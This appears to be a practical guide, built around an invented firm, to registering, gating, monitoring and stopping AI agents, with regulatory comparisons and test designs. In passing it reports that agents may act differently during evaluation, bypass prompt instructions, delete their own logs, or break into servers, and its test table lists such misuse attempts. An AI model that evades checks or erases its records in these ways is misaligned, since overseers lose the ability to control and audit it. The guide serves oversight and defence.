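On a Saturday morning, a manufacturer recalls a $220 coffee machine, and the firm has sold 2,000 of them. Approving the refunds at two minutes each would take 67 hours, so the refunds manager wants the agent to pay them without asking for approval.

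A manager from another department can grant an exception. It covers this agent and this product, allows one refund per order and no more than 2,000 in total, and ends at 9 a.m. on Monday. The gateway still checks the agent's identity and version. On Monday, someone who had no part in the decision checks 50 of the payments. If the firm keeps granting the same exception, its normal limit is probably wrong, and the change to that limit should go through the deployment gate.

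Some actions should have no emergency exception. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a user who insists has to leave that mode or run the command personally. The firm can treat the deletion of customer records the same way. A staff member who has to delete them on a Saturday does it from their own account and is accountable for it.

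If the registry itself fails, the gateway can use a saved copy for up to an hour rather than refuse every request, which would stop all the firm's agents at once. The copy won't show suspensions made after it was saved, so whoever suspends an agent also disables its identity in the login system.

### Log, warn, then refuse

If the firm switched on all these checks in one morning, it would break agents that people depend on. It introduces them in stages:

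| Stage | What happens to a request that fails a check | What the firm learns or fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It goes ahead, and the gateway records that it would have refused it | Wrong registry entries and unlisted identities |
| Warn | It goes ahead, and the owner receives the date on which such requests will start to fail | Which owners respond |
| Refuse | The gateway blocks it and tells the owner why | Which jobs the firm overlooked |

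Suppose the gateway logs 12,500 requests in the first ten working days and would have refused 700. In 400 cases, developers had updated an agent but not its registry entry. In another 200, someone had copied a limit incorrectly. The other 100 came from identities not listed in the registry. If the gateway had refused requests from the first day, six in seven refusals would have blocked approved agents doing their normal jobs.

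An unlisted agent has no recorded owner, so the warning goes to whoever administers its account. Some people will ignore every warning. The firm can find them by refusing requests from unlisted agents for one hour, at an announced time when staff are available to deal with complaints.

The firm starts logging when its 30-day period for reporting agents begins. When that period ends, the gateway starts refusing unlisted agents at the payment and customer data systems, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. Other systems spend another month at the warning stage. Changes to suppliers' bank details skip the first two stages, because a single mistake could cost more than a month of delays would.

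The logs may miss agents that run only at quarter-end, so for the first three months the firm lets someone on the operations team allow a refused request through once, after finding out what the agent is for.

Before it starts logging, the firm also sets the date when refusals will begin and names the person who has to approve any postponement. The gateway doesn't stop anything during the first two stages, and departments will keep asking for more time.

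## Checking that the registry is complete and the owners respond

The invented firm's registry now lists 240 agents, each with owners who have accepted the role, and its gateway refuses requests from unlisted agents. An assessor, such as an auditor or a large customer's security team, will want evidence of this. How much evidence the assessor can demand depends partly on whether the rules they cite are law or advice.

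### Law and advice

The most direct advice on registries comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, in joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They recommend keeping a trusted registry that links each identity to authorised roles, comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it.

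The agencies address this advice mainly to developers, and suggest that companies using agents consult it when choosing a product. They don't specify how often to make the comparison or how to find out what is running. They advise companies that operate agents to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, test how they respond to incidents, and regularly audit changes to identities and privileges. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invented firm arguably departed from that by letting an agent pay refunds, so an assessor could ask how it justified the decision.

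IMDA published the latest edition of Singapore's framework, version 1.5, on 20 May 2026. It recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that an organisation can see which agents it has deployed and remove identities it no longer needs. Records should also show the capacity in which an agent acted, for example independently or for a particular user. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

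IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work among senior decision-makers, product teams, security teams and users. PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and staff must review each draft before relying on it.

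The EU's AI Act is law, but most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk because of their use. The invented firm's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the recruitment agent inside its HR software probably is, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

Article 26 of the Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use such a system. A deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and retain any logs it controls for at least six months. A manager who is listed as the owner but can't stop the agent would hardly meet the authority requirement.

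Registration is mostly the supplier's job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of the high-risk systems on the Act's list must enter themselves and each system in an EU database before putting it on the market. This applies even if the provider has concluded that a listed system isn't high-risk. Public authorities that deploy these systems must also register, but an ordinary private firm generally doesn't have to. The recruitment agent's entry would describe the supplier's product, so an assessor couldn't learn from it who is responsible for the agent inside the invented firm.

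None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

| Source | Status | Does it call for an internal registry of all agents? |
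|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | Advice, on this point mainly to developers | Recommends a trusted registry |
| Singapore's framework | Advice to organisations | Recommends central tracking of all agent identities |
| EU AI Act | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | No |

So none of the three legally requires a firm to list all its agents. A deployer will still need some kind of list to comply with the AI Act, because it can't assign oversight of a high-risk agent it doesn't know about.

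A firm can also be liable for an agent it never listed. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that directors ought to know about unapproved agents in their company, even if they don't. The rulings they rely on for this concern other risks, such as cyber security, so a court might treat unapproved agents differently.

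The assessor's best basis for these checks is often a promise the firm has made. If the firm has stated in its policy or a customer's contract that every agent has an owner who can stop it, the assessor can ask for proof.

### Public registers of agents

A firm's own registry is of little use to outsiders. When agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but they couldn't look up whose it was. Several scholars have proposed public registers of agents. *AI Model Registries* (2024) compares them with company registration, which requires a company to name someone authorised to receive legal papers, so that anyone who wants to sue it knows whom to serve.

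The proposals differ in how much they would record. According to Blycha and colleagues, among the ideas the legal scholar Noam Kolt surveyed is an identifier showing that an agent took part in an activity, which he draws partly from Alan Chan and colleagues. He also covered identifiers comparable to business registrations. Kevin Werbach proposes three tiers of registration. The lowest gives the agent a unique identifier, the middle one adds its function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy, and the highest adds a bond and a contract for settling disputes.

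Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, and the law would not attribute an action without one to the A-corp. The certificate would make the action traceable to the human owners, much as banks' identity checks connect a payment to a person.

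Arbel and colleagues also want the law to be able to penalise the right agent, which is difficult when agents copy themselves and disappear. They expect the agents running an A-corp to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because otherwise they could lose the A-corp's money and computing power. They think each A-corp would, over time, behave like a single actor that responds to fines. Nobody has yet run an A-corp to test this prediction.

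| Proposal | What the public record would show | What would give it force |
|---|---|---|
| Werbach | The agent and, in the higher tiers, its deployer and limits | Legal protection for those who register, a bond, and a procedure for disputes |
| Arbel and colleagues | A company run by agents, and its human owners | Actions without a certificate have no legal effect |
| Blycha and colleagues | The agent, the person or company responsible, and the documents that define its authority | Software checks each important action against those documents first |

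A public register would help most with agents that deal openly with strangers. Wikipedia's editors could have used one to find the operator of TomWikiAssist, and a supplier that receives an unusual order from the invented firm's purchasing agent could use one to find out whom to call.

The main objection is that a public entry doesn't control what the agent does. Blycha and colleagues criticise the EU database for this, because it records that a system exists and who provides it but doesn't tie the system's behaviour to that record. Werbach's bond and dispute procedure apply only after an agent has exceeded its registered function. Blycha and colleagues would have software refuse such an action, or pass it to a person, before the agent takes it. However, they are promoting their own design and list testing it in practice among the open questions.

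Their design also works only where someone checks the agent's credentials. An agent that sells its work or buys computing time has to deal with a counterparty, who can refuse it if it has no credentials. An agent that breaks into a server presents none, so this kind of register probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The invented firm wouldn't have found the invoice agent through such a register either, because the clerk would have had to register the agent first.

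### Sampling accounts from the access logs

An assessor who samples 60 entries from the firm's registry can check whether those entries are accurate. She can't find agents missing from the registry this way, because every agent she picks is in it. To find unregistered agents, she needs to sample from the logs of the systems that agents act on.

Software can do part of this check by comparing every agent identity in the logs with the registry each night. An identity that appears in the logs but not in the registry may belong to a shadow agent. If a registered agent is missing from the logs, somebody may have switched it off without closing its entry, or it may run only once a year.

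This comparison misses agents that borrow a person's login, as the invoice agent did. The assessor therefore has to sample staff accounts too. Suppose 1,500 accounts, belonging to people and software, used the firm's main systems last quarter. She picks 60 at random, looks at the apps connected to each account and its activity at odd hours, and asks the holder what runs under it. (All the figures for the tests here are invented.)

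If none of the 60 accounts hides an unregistered agent, the true share is probably below 5%. If it were exactly 5%, each account she picked would have a 95% chance of being clean, and all 60 would be clean only about one time in 22:

chance of finding none = 0.95^60 = about 0.046

If 6 of the 60 accounts hide one, her best estimate is 10%, and the true share probably lies between about 5% and 20%.

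A rate just below 5% would still mean nearly 75 of the 1,500 accounts. The firm had earlier estimated that 60 agents remained unfound. If all 60 are still running, each under a different account, they make up 4% of the accounts, and a sample of 60 accounts would miss all of them about 9% of the time. A clean sample of this size therefore doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

A larger sample narrows the range. When a random sample finds nothing, the highest likely share is about 3 divided by the sample size.

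| Accounts checked, all clean | Share probably below | Accounts that could still hide an agent | Time needed at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 75 | 20 hours |
| 150 | 2% | 30 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 | 100 hours |

The firm can get more from 20 hours of work by starting with the accounts that could do the most harm. If only 200 accounts can move money or change bank details, and a sample of 60 of them turns up no unregistered agents, then probably no more than ten of the 200 are used by one.

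The calculation assumes that the checkers recognise every agent they come across. If they miss half, a clean sample of 60 shows only that the share is below about 10%. The firm can measure how often they miss one by connecting harmless test agents to ten volunteers' accounts, adding those accounts to the sample without telling the checkers, and counting how many they spot. The ten test accounts don't count towards the estimate.

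To measure coverage, the assessor samples actions instead of accounts. She draws risky actions from the target systems' logs, discarding any that people took themselves, until she has 60 taken by agents. If 6 of these never went through an approval gate, coverage is probably between 80% and 95%. Busier agents are more likely to appear in this sample, which is right for measuring coverage but would distort a count of agents.

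Neither sample includes agents that never connect to the firm's systems, such as the one in a salesman's personal account, so the firm still has to ask staff about those.

### Paging owners without warning

The six agencies advise testing incident response, and EU trading firms already have to test whether they can reach staff outside trading hours. The invented firm runs its test by paging the people responsible for 30 randomly chosen agents during a quarter, at random times, day and night. Each page goes through the same system as a real alert, and the firm wants each agent stopped within 30 minutes.

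| What happened | Drills |
|---|---|
| Someone answered and stopped the agent in time | 22 |
| Someone answered but lacked permission to stop the agent, so it stopped late | 4 |
| Someone answered and used a control that hid the agent from users but left it running | 1 |
| Nobody answered the first two pages, and the central team stopped the agent in time | 3 |

Someone on the rota answered 27 of the 30 pages (90%). For the three that nobody on the rota answered, the central team stopped the agent in time. In five other cases, the agent kept running after someone had answered, and the firm would have missed these if it had timed only the answers.

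With only 30 drills, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The firm can fix the permissions of the four engineers who couldn't stop their agents without a more precise estimate.

The firm measures how long a stop takes, from the page to the agent's last action in the target system's log, because the responder may believe the agent has stopped when it hasn't. Suppose an agent orders stock through a supplier's website with a key that lasts an hour. The page goes out at 2:00, and the engineer disables the agent's identity at 2:12. The supplier's site keeps accepting the old key until it expires at 2:50, and the log shows the agent's last order at 2:48, so the stop took 48 minutes rather than the 12 the engineer would report.

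Stopping a live agent interrupts work, so the firm uses a test copy for most drills. But a copy may have different permissions or a different off switch, so at least once a year, at a quiet time, the firm stops each live agent that can move money and checks that the person with authority to restart it can do so.

Thirty drills a quarter is slightly more than two a week. About a third fall between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., so the engineer on call can expect a drill to wake her in most weeks on duty. Staff know drills happen but not when, and the firm doesn't punish slow answers, because people who fear blame will look for ways off the rota. More frequent drills might teach staff to assume every page is a drill.

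Business owners need a different test because they aren't expected to answer at night. The assessor can send the refunds manager an ordinary request, such as one to raise the refund agent's limit to $250, and check whether she makes a reasoned decision within two working days. If her deputy answers because she changed jobs in August, the registry entry is out of date.

### Sending a request that the gateway should refuse

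To test the gateway, the firm gives a harmless program its own identity, leaves it out of the registry, and has it try to pay one cent into the firm's own account. The gateway should refuse the payment and alert the security team. If the team gets no alert, the test has failed even if the gateway refused the payment, because a real shadow agent could go on to try other systems.

A simple script is better for testing the gateway than an AI agent told to misbehave, because the model might decline the instruction and never send a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt. It also advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment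 to confirm that the restrictions work.

The script should try several kinds of request:

| What the script presents | What should happen | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A valid identity with no registry entry | The gateway refuses and alerts the security team | That system still only logs or warns |
| A retired agent's key | The gateway refuses and alerts the security team | Somebody closed the entry but left the key working |
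| A registered identity, asking for a tool that its entry doesn't list | The gateway refuses and tells the owner | The gateway checks who is asking but not what for |
| A registered identity, asking to delete its own log entries | The system holds the request until a person has reviewed it | An agent could erase the evidence of what it did |
| A tester's own staff login, used every ten minutes all night | The payments go through, but monitoring flags the pattern | Nobody would notice another invoice agent |

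The agencies recommend human review before any deletion of logs. The firm gives the script log entries that nobody needs, so that nothing important is lost if the review step fails to stop a deletion.

The firm can also have the script request a $350 refund on a made-up order when no approver is available. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when its supervisors are unreachable, and the firm has set its refund gate to do that. If the refund goes through after 30 minutes, someone has changed the setting.

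The firm runs the script against each system, because the payment system could pass the test while the customer database fails it. The firm repeats the test whenever it changes the gateway. A few people know about the test in advance and can stop it. They also set a date when the script's access ends, because a forgotten script with working keys would be another unlisted program to find.

### Tracing an old action to its owner

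The assessor picks a $310 refund from June and asks someone on the security team who has never worked with the refund agent to trace it. That person has an hour to find out which agent paid it, which version was running, who approved the payment, who owned the agent then and who owns it now.

He finds the identity "refund-household" in the payment log after four minutes and the current owner in the registry three minutes later. The gateway's records show which clerk approved the refund. He then gets stuck trying to find which version was running at the time, because the registry shows only the current one, version 29, and the developers have to search their own records for the date of each release. He finishes after 70 minutes. To fix this, the registry needs to record the dates of every version and every change of owner.

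An assessor should trace several actions, including one by a helper agent and one that is nearly six months old, because the AI Act's high-risk rules require logs to be kept for at least six months. The refund agent's helpers pose the same problem as a hypothetical case described by the six agencies, in which decisions by several agents lead to a payment error and nobody can tell which agent caused it because each has its own incomplete log.

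A trace can also lead to the right owner but give the wrong explanation. If an attacker steals an agent's key, the log shows a trusted agent doing its job. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that an attacker who takes over an agent can't alter its record. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies, records every step its payroll agent takes, including actions its controls block, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

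Some traces will fail because the agent started work before it was registered. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. The invoice agent worked under the clerk's login, but a note in its replacement's registry entry would at least show the next investigator where the reliable record begins.

The firm should also run the search in reverse, by listing everything one agent did during a chosen week. If a version of the agent turns out to be faulty, the firm will need that list to correct the results.

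### What to report

The number of registered agents is a poor measure of success. Suppose it rises from 240 to 290 in a year while the fleet grows from an estimated 300 to 400. The registered share of the fleet has then fallen from 80% to about 73%. A team with a target for the count could also reach it by approving everything automatically or splitting one agent into several entries, and it would have a reason to keep unused agents on the list.

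The firm reports the following measures instead, along with how many accounts, drills or actions each is based on:

| Measure | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agents found per 60 accounts sampled from logs | Any that can move money or change customer data | Contain the agent, then find out why earlier searches missed it |
| Share of agents' risky actions that pass through a gate | It falls while the registry grows | Add a gate at the system with the most bypasses |
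| Time from a page to an answer | The first two pages often go unanswered | Correct the rota and contact details |
| Time from a page to the agent's last action | The agent acts after someone has "stopped" it | Use shorter-lived keys, or name a different control in the instructions |
| Forbidden test requests refused and reported | One goes through, or nobody receives the alert | Turn on refusals at that system, or send alerts to someone who reads them |
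| Time to trace an old action to an owner | The trail ends at a shared or personal login | Give the agent its own identity and keep its history |
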